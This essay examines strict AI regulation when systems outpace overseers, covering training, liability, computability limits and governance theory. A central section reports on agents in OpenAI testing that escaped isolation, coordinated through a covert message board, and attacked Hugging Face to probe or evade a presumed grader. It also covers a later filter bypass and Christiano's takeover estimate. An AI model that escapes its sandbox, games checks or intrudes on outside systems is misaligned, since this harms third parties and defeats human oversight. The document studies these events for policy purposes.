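# Strict AI regulation when systems exceed their overseers' understanding

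## The terms and the argument in outline

Strict AI regulation means binding rules under which a public authority can refuse, halt or punish the development or release of an AI system. Many researchers and some AI companies want such rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A common argument is that the risks are serious, but a regulator can enforce a safety rule only if somebody can tell whether a system complies, which becomes harder as systems outperform the people who check them. Some who make this argument call for early legislation, others for rules that an inspector can check without understanding the system, and others for a ban.

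The argument's scope depends on what it means to understand a system and on what a rule governs. Both questions are easier to answer if the reader knows roughly how developers make these systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (called weights or parameters) that a computer uses to turn a text or an image into an output. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. Dean Ball explains in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the weights start out random, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and when the prediction is wrong, the procedure adjusts the weights until predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage (pre-training) uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months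 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model examples of good work in a particular field, reward the outputs that people prefer, or reward correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. They also train many recent models to write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought that overseers can read. A model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools such as a web browser and set to pursue a goal with little supervision.

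The developer therefore knows the training procedure in detail and can look up every weight, but cannot work out the system's behaviour from the weights. One reason is that concepts are rarely stored in separate units. Researchers once found a single unit in a very small language model that seemed to hold everything the model had about Canada, but large models have far more concepts than units, so one unit responds to several unrelated concepts and each concept is spread across many units. Researchers can partly separate the concepts with a second network. Ball says that tens of millions have been recovered this way, which he believes is still a small fraction of the total. The developer cannot infer the behaviour from the training objective either, because the objective captures only part of what the developer wants. A model can learn to predict the next word without learning to be accurate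 or helpful.

### Strict regulation and its overseers

"Strict" describes the authority's power over the system, however long or demanding the rules are, so even a one-sentence ban can be strict. Voluntary commitments don't give an authority that power. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, but a company can rewrite its own framework. A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the authority or the public something, such as its test results. The authority may fine a company that fails to disclose, but it gains no say over the system. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards but still lets it decide whether to release the system.

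Actual laws mix these forms. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act combines outright prohibitions with a conformity assessment (a check against set requirements, modelled on European product-safety law), while a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. An early American proposal falls just outside the definition because it included no power to refuse a release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) suggested that a new agency certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay regardless of fault. Uncertified systems could still go on sale, and the penalty would work through the courts and the price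 of insurance.

An overseer is whoever must judge whether a system is acceptable. This may be the person operating it, the developer, an outside auditor or a state regulator. The operator sees outputs in one setting. The developer knows what data went into training, which safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and it often has more capable models in-house than any it has released. An auditor sees what the developer or the law allows. Embedded evaluators, who are outside or government testers working inside the company with access to unreleased models, see more than most. The regulator has legal power but often lacks the staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to deliver.

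The capability gap is how far a system outperforms its overseer at a task. It varies by overseer and by task, so a system has no single gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they do very well on hard benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. An inspector may be far behind a model in mathematics but easily catch its mistakes elsewhere. The limiting case is superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so the gap would be wide for every human overseer on nearly every task.

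### Three senses of "understanding"

A novice who knows little more than the rules of chess watches a grandmaster play. When the grandmaster gives up a rook on the twentieth move, the novice can't tell whether this is brilliant or a blunder. Thirty moves later, the grandmaster delivers checkmate. The novice can confirm this as reliably as a world champion could, by going through every possible reply and finding that none saves the king.

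Understanding can mean knowing how the system works inside. For the novice, that would be knowing what the grandmaster is thinking. The overseer of a neural network has one advantage over the novice, since engineers can measure everything inside the network with perfect precision. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, doubts that these measurements will lead to a full explanation. He cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the behavior of some systems can't be predicted by a shortcut. Even someone who knows every rule such a system follows can find out what it will do only by carrying out the computation.

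Understanding a system can also mean predicting what it will do. A chess novice cannot predict a grandmaster's next move; if he could, he would play as well himself. But he can predict with some confidence that the grandmaster will beat a weak opponent, so it may be possible to predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Scherer points to chess programs whose moves go against the basic principles of human strategy, and to C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer tissue. C-Path found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to a patient's prospects than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. A computer can search through many more possibilities than a person, who runs short of time and settles for a satisfactory one. Scherer adds that designers want answers like these, so a system may act in ways no one foresaw and still do what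 they built it to do.

Regulators mostly want a narrower prediction, that a system will not do certain harmful things whatever its users ask. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can yet give a robust assurance of that kind for AI. The usual substitute is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its value as a forecast depends partly on evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

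The third meaning is being able to check the output, as the novice checks the mate. Some AI output can be checked this way, such as a mathematical proof in a formal language, which either passes a mechanical check or fails it. Much other output is harder to check, like the rook sacrifice. Examples include a business strategy, a research plan, and a long program with a flaw that will surface in a year. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways for weaker overseers to judge the work of stronger systems, including work that is hard to check.

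A wide gap in understanding does not always prevent overseers from checking a system's work. Computers have completely solved certain chess endings by reasoning backwards from checkmate, and some of the forced wins run to more than 500 moves. Grandmasters understand most of those moves little better than beginners do, but both can recognize the checkmate at the end.

Legal rules can require any of these, and it matters which. A US Senate policy roadmap states that the opacity of some AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates, meaning an understanding of its inner workings. Ball answers that rules expecting perfect explainability are "unlikely to age well", but he expects diligent engineers to make the systems fairly, perhaps very, predictable. These two views are consistent, and his objection to a law that required explanation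 would not apply to one that required predictability.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule about AI needs an object, and what the overseer has to establish changes with the object.

- The inputs are the chips, electricity, data and computing time that go into a model. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation (counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP) above which a rule applies, is a rule on inputs. The inspector has to count, and need not know what the finished model can do. In 2016 Scherer listed among the obstacles to regulation that AI research might require little physical infrastructure; developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.
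- The development process covers how a company protects its weights from theft, which tests it runs, who may approve a release and how it reports incidents. An inspector can follow the paper trail. A company could take every prescribed step and still end up with a dangerous model.
- The model itself comes under a rule that, for instance, forbids the release of any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The law may also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Either way somebody has to judge the system.
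- Rules on uses leave the technology alone and govern where people apply it. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, among them education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents strain this approach, because it assumes a system with clear bounds at deployment and a fairly stable risk afterwards.
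- Harm is the last point at which law can take hold. No one needs to understand a system to see an injury, though a court must still trace the injury to someone's choice, with the model's developer, the builder of the application, the deployer and the user all possibly responsible. Scherer's worry about waiting this long is that control, once lost, may be hard to regain. He separates a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible can no longer control the system, from a loss of general control, where no human can.

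The novice could serve as arbiter at the grandmaster's game, because he can watch the clock, check that each move is legal and record the result. He could not adjudicate an unfinished game, because he would have to judge from the board who was going to win. A regulator who must approve a model before its release has much the same problem as an adjudicator.

### The argument and three responses

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises.

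1. The risks from the most capable AI systems justify strict regulation.
2. Strict regulation works only if someone other than the developer can tell whether a system meets the rules.
3. The ability to tell falls as the capability gap grows.
4. The capability gap is growing.

It follows that rules that depend on judging the system will fail.

People who accept the first premise usually have in mind the misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI systems. Incidents in 2026, in which agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems, have given them new examples to cite. The second premise excludes the developer because the developer has a stake in the answer. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

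The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, generalizes this premise, arguing that theories of governance assume that governors and governed have roughly equal mental ability, which he calls cognitive comparability. But "tell" in the short form above could mean something as easy as confirming a checkmate or as hard as judging a sacrifice in chess, and the premise is a much bolder claim in the first sense.

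People cite the pace of improvement in support of the fourth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. METR, a research group that measures this, reported a faster rate in January 2026. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could shorten the doubling time further.

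The conclusion carries no date, and it covers only rules that depend on judging the system. Those two limits leave room for different responses.

Some people conclude that legislators should act early, while regulators can still follow much of what the systems do, so that institutions and legal powers are in place before regulators fall further behind. Acting early means legislating on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

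Others would regulate what an inspector can check without understanding the system. In practice, this means setting rules for inputs and the development process instead of judging the system itself. Such rules limit danger only to the extent that what they measure rises and falls with the danger.

The remaining response is prohibition. On this view, if no overseer can tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones above some level of capability, nobody should build systems above that level. A ban spares the regulator from judging each system on its merits, but it still requires a limit and a way to detect when a developer has exceeded it. A legislature could combine these responses by passing a law this year that counts training computation and forbids any training run above a fixed amount.

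## Reasons for strict regulation on safety grounds

The first premise is that the risks from frontier models justify strict regulation. Few products face such rules. A company that sells a faulty toaster loses customers and pays damages, and the prospect of both keeps most manufacturers careful. Proponents of strict regulation argue that these pressures may fail for frontier models, because the harm could be too large to repair, most of it would fall on people who never dealt with the company, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

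Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, listed large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of systems that pursue goals on their own. Less extreme mistakes can also be irreversible. A company that has published a model's weights, for example, cannot recall the copies, whatever it later learns about the model. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describe an experiment on a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million and whose weights outsiders could modify. The model refused to help obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but it complied after researchers at MIT spent about $200 on further training. Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

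Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, instead of waiting for particular applications to cause trouble. The obvious alternative is to rely on liability.

### Why liability is too weak

Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars plans to release a model that carries a 1% risk of causing 20 trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1% of 20 trillion, or 200 billion dollars. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of 1 trillion, or 10 billion dollars. The other 190 billion dollars of expected harm falls on everyone else.

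This distorts decisions about safety. A 30-billion-dollar testing programme that halved the risk would spare the world 100 billion dollars of expected harm, but it would spare the company only 5 billion. A company that looked only at its own accounts would skip the programme, even if the courts worked perfectly and made it pay every dollar it had.

Liability is inadequate when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. It works well enough for a model that causes $500 million of damage, but a developer could not pay for $20 trillion. Compulsory insurance raises the limit to what insurers can pay, but they could not pay that much either.

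The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a company ran a catastrophic risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had money. This helps if smaller accidents usually give plenty of warning before a disaster. In the example above, the chance of a smaller accident that ended in court would have to be 20%, twenty times the chance of the catastrophe itself, to bring the company's expected bill up to 200 billion dollars without charging it more than it is worth.

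The calculation also assumes that companies care only about money. The people who run them would suffer in a global catastrophe like anyone else, and some clearly worry about it. But an executive would bear only one person's share of the harm while receiving a much larger share of the profits.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. To investigate, two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

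The trouble started in training, two months earlier. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a stray file behind. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

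On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

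The next day agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that serve its datasets, obtained administrator-level access to a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

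Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and more than two months since the first notes on the server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

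The agents seemed to be trying to get a passing score. The test required them to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be done that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers within hours, but they expected a checker to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. Much of their later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how this checker worked or to get past it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a checker, and the answers would have passed.

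The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 21 as wanting to help other agents, with many assigned several motives. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

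The damage was limited. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. It is more worrying that OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, and that an outsider both suffered the harm and discovered it. A duty to report the alert to a regulator that could halt the test might have prevented the attack. It might also have made no difference, since OpenAI's staff misjudged the test despite knowing more about it than any regulator would have.

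OpenAI points out that it ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on its products, and says those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. This offers its customers some reassurance, but developers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so a model may be most dangerous inside the company, before anyone applies to release it. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the research model.

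Outsiders know much of this because OpenAI let the investigators in, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice. But OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published text. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they say their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on invitations, so they would not have this concern.

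### Christiano's estimate of the risk

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Paul Christiano took a similar view in his three public Hinton Lectures of 2026, also given in a personal capacity. Christiano helped invent the technique of training language models on human preferences, headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

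His central claim is that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

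Developers train models by rewarding high scores, which teaches the models to pursue them, and some cheat, lie or manipulate people to do so. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. He also expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which could soon produce billions of agents that think faster than people and outperform the best humans at almost everything. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take full control.

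Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. A sceptic could conclude that the agents were pursuing only a test score, not power. Christiano thinks this pursuit of the score is the danger, because more capable agents could come to treat their human supervisors as another obstacle to it. The July evidence can't settle this, partly because nobody asked the investigators to find out how far the agents would have gone.

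Christiano says that any number is a subjective opinion, and that his estimate is not based on a quantitative model or a record of similar events. Other well-informed people give much lower estimates. The premise can still hold despite that disagreement, since the liability example used a risk of 1%.

### What companies have done on their own

Legislators would have less reason to act if they could trust companies to stop when the danger rose. Anthropic made the best-known promise to do so in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before it had adequate safeguards.

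Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's own assessment, in Anthropic (2026), is more detailed and reports some benefits. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same principles.

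The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had envisaged for the highest levels.

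Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up its promise to pause before that promise had been tested. The argument may well be right, but it does not apply to a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic accepts this, saying that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were good enough.

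The months after the Hugging Face attack provide better evidence for self-regulation. OpenAI paused some of its reward-based training for two weeks in August and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had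 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October, after it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

No law forced OpenAI to give up that release, and doing so presumably cost it money. Companies can evidently show some restraint despite competition. OpenAI also acted within days, faster than most regulators could have gathered the facts.

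The pauses at OpenAI followed incidents. OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it would end, and nobody outside the company could extend it or confirm that the problem was fixed. The September escape came a little over three weeks after the largest training run was cleared to start. The problem may require a pause of a year, and a company that feels able to stop for two weeks may be unable to stop for that long.

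Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about companies acting alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. The other two depend on competitors and governments, so no company can take them alone. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month is also voluntary.

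### Objections and replies

The most developed alternative to strict regulation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even once the technology is ready. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so a good email filter at the receiving end is a better defence. They recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that restricting the technology to a few approved companies would reduce resilience by creating single points of failure.

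The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to catch the intruders, and it recovered. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A rule keeping such models off the market would have made the defence harder.

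The incident also shows a gap in the argument that slow adoption protects the public. Slow adoption limits the harm from products, but this was a research model, and it reached Hugging Face from inside OpenAI though no organisation had adopted it. Resilience also depends on having a chance to recover, which Christiano and Bengio and colleagues doubt in the worst cases. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as better defences and incident reporting, would be useful alongside strict regulation. The main conflict is over rules that restrict who may have a capable model.

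Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which profits when companies build more AI, holds that safety is an engineering matter. What went wrong in July partly supports him, because many of the failures were ordinary engineering ones. Agents shared the same password to an internal server, many had impossible tasks, and an alert went to people who did not see its importance. OpenAI's remedies are largely tighter network controls, better monitoring and a clearer chain of command. But researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Even if engineers can solve the problem, someone besides the developer has to judge whether they have, as happens with a bridge before it opens to traffic.

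Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, doubts that current research will lead to the takeover Christiano fears. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the takeover scenario is further off and there is more time to write good laws. But he is objecting to one method, and another might succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also needed only to be good at hacking, numerous and very persistent, which did not require human-level intelligence in general.

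The last objection is that regulation delays AI's benefits. People will die of diseases that an earlier model might have helped to cure. Arbel and colleagues agree that the benefits could be enormous and deserve equal weight, but reply that without guardrails many of them will fail to appear or will go only to a few.

A delay to AI systems can cost more or less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a rule holds back the most capable systems by six months, and those systems would have added 1 trillion dollars a year to world output. The delay costs 500 billion dollars. If it eliminates a 1% risk of 20 trillion dollars of harm, it saves an expected 200 billion dollars, and the world would have been better off without the rule. Now suppose the harm is a permanent loss of control, valued at 1,000 trillion dollars, or roughly nine years of world output. The same delay then breaks even if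 it removes a risk of one in 2,000.

The case for a strict rule that delays every system depends heavily on the worst outcomes and on whether a delay would make them less likely. A rule that stopped only the dangerous systems would have much smaller drawbacks and be easier to justify, if the authority could tell which systems were dangerous.

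## Whether an overseer must be as capable as the system

Most people who rely on an expert could not do the expert's job. Most patients could not perform surgery, and few legislators could run a central bank. So a capability gap alone does not prove the third premise, that as the gap grows, overseers become less able to tell whether a system is acceptable. Defenders of the premise draw on political theory about what oversight requires and on mathematical limits to what anyone can prove about a computer program.

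### Cognitive comparability

Rost tests his thesis on an extreme case. He imagines a superintelligent system that holds a limited public office, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty, and that at least tries to do the job properly. He asks whether the usual restraints on public power would still work.

Three of those restraints depend on somebody who can judge the system independently. Legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can follow. Accountability requires an outside body that can see what the office-holder did, demand a justification and impose a penalty. Power is contestable only if the people subject to it can challenge a decision and get it changed. Rost uses a theory in which even a benevolent ruler dominates people who cannot challenge and change decisions.

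A central bank is fairly accountable. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators with economists on their staff can compare inflation with the target, question the governor and appoint someone else next time. If one check is weak, the others still work. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of serious failures will together miss only one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same person's judgement, they may miss the same failures, and then they are no better than one check. Rost expects this when the gap between system and overseer is large, because each check depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate the system.

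Rost thinks better institutions could repair some of the damage. An independent body could enforce the limits of the system's mandate, and several systems could check one another so that a single failure would not cause the whole arrangement to fail. Accountability and the power to correct or shut down the system depend more on technical progress. He sees no way for institutions to fix the problems of legitimacy or domination, because existing theories do not explain what it means to justify a decision to people who could never follow the reasons.

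These last two problems are less serious for a regulator. Rost's system governs people, whereas a system under strict regulation is a product that needs permission. The regulator, not the system, owes citizens an explanation, and it can give one that anybody understands, which is that the company did not show that its system was safe. The regulator still has to evaluate the company's evidence, so the accountability problem remains. Rost says better technology might solve that problem, although he warns that the joint failure of the checks may be more fundamental.

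Rost (2026) also has little evidence from practice for his thesis. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, he compares six existing regimes but accepts that he cannot separate the effect of a capability gap from that of weak institutions. Critics could also object that he chose democratic standards which a superintelligence fails by definition. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for human institutions, so they do not predetermine the outcome. That is a fair answer, but he still assumes from the start that nobody can follow the system's reasoning, which leaves open whether people could oversee it by other means.

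### When the agent understands the principal better

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess the results and end the arrangement. A car owner, for example, knows less about engines than her mechanic, but she can tell whether the car starts, ask another garage for its opinion and switch mechanics. Rost argues that when the gap between them is large, the relationship may reverse, so that the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent.

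Such an agent could predict what the principal would check. For example, a legislature might judge an AI system by whether inflation stays near 2%. A system that knew exactly how statisticians compile the price index could hold down the prices in the index while other prices rose, and the legislature would think the system had succeeded. Rost also points out that the system's decisions would change the economy, so it would be hard to say how things would have gone without it.

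OpenAI's agents made a crude attempt to learn about a checker by attacking Hugging Face, but the checker apparently did not exist. The agents could hack into another company, but they did not understand their own overseers.

Developers also have advantages over a model that no employer has over an employee. They can run thousands of copies, each in a slightly different situation, and compare the results. They can also restart a copy from the same point as often as they like. These methods can work even if the model is cleverer than the developer, provided it behaves in the experiment as it would elsewhere.

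### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers claim to have proved that nobody can verify a superintelligence. Their proofs start from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose somebody has written such a program, called Oracle. They could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Oracle to find out whether that program would stop or run forever if given its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Oracle answers about it, so Oracle is wrong and cannot exist.

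*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to harm. It describes a program that first runs any other program in isolation, so that the other program can do no damage, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The combined program harms people only if the original one stops. A harm detector that worked on every possible program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the point to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

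Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude from this that no procedure can decide in every case whether the superintelligence will cause harm.

The proof is sound, but it gives the third premise very little support because it doesn't depend on a gap between overseer and system. Even a computer far more intelligent than the system it was checking could not solve the halting problem. People have always lived with this limit. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but their theorem does not settle that.

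The theorem also concerns every possible program, whereas a regulator has to judge one at a time. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, compares this with mathematics in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. It also accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, which is a more serious problem for regulators than the theorem.

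The search for busy beavers illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. As of 2021, the best program found with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not determined whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration resolved all of these cases in 2024. No single method can settle this question for programs of every size, and the work grows without limit as the programs get larger.

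Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an inspector could in principle try every input to an ordinary neural network and check every output, because real computers are finite and the network always finishes its calculation. But there are more than 10^300 possible inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, which is too many to try. They suggest building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, or adding a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. A filter works only if somebody can write down what counts as unacceptable. It also checks one output at a time, so it could miss harm from an agent that acts in a loop and takes a series of individually acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues would therefore also force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

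Systems that change themselves are harder to oversee. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He adds that using another AI to check does not help, because any system able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need an auditor. His preprint does allow for checking one fixed system at one moment. A regulator could therefore require a new approval after every change, although this would be slow and expensive for a system that changed every hour.

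The regulator's greatest advantage is that it can approve only the systems developers have shown to be safe and refuse the rest, without having to classify every system correctly. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 90 are safe, but can prove the safety of only 30. The regulator approves those 30 and refuses 70, including 60 safe ones. Rice's theorem means that any such procedure must refuse some safe systems, but not that it must approve any dangerous ones.

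This makes refusal a workable rule, but following it may mean giving up a great deal. Nobody can prove that today's frontier models are safe, so a regulator that insisted on mathematical proof would refuse them all, in effect banning them. A regulator that accepted weaker evidence would sometimes make mistakes, and it could not use computability theory to work out how often.

### Yampolskiy on prediction and control

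Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a much stronger conclusion. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He would allow systems that are superhuman only in a narrow field, such as finding a cure for a particular disease. He bases his case partly on a claim about prediction and partly on one about control.

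In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out exact and complete prediction, but Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict some things about a smarter system. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win.

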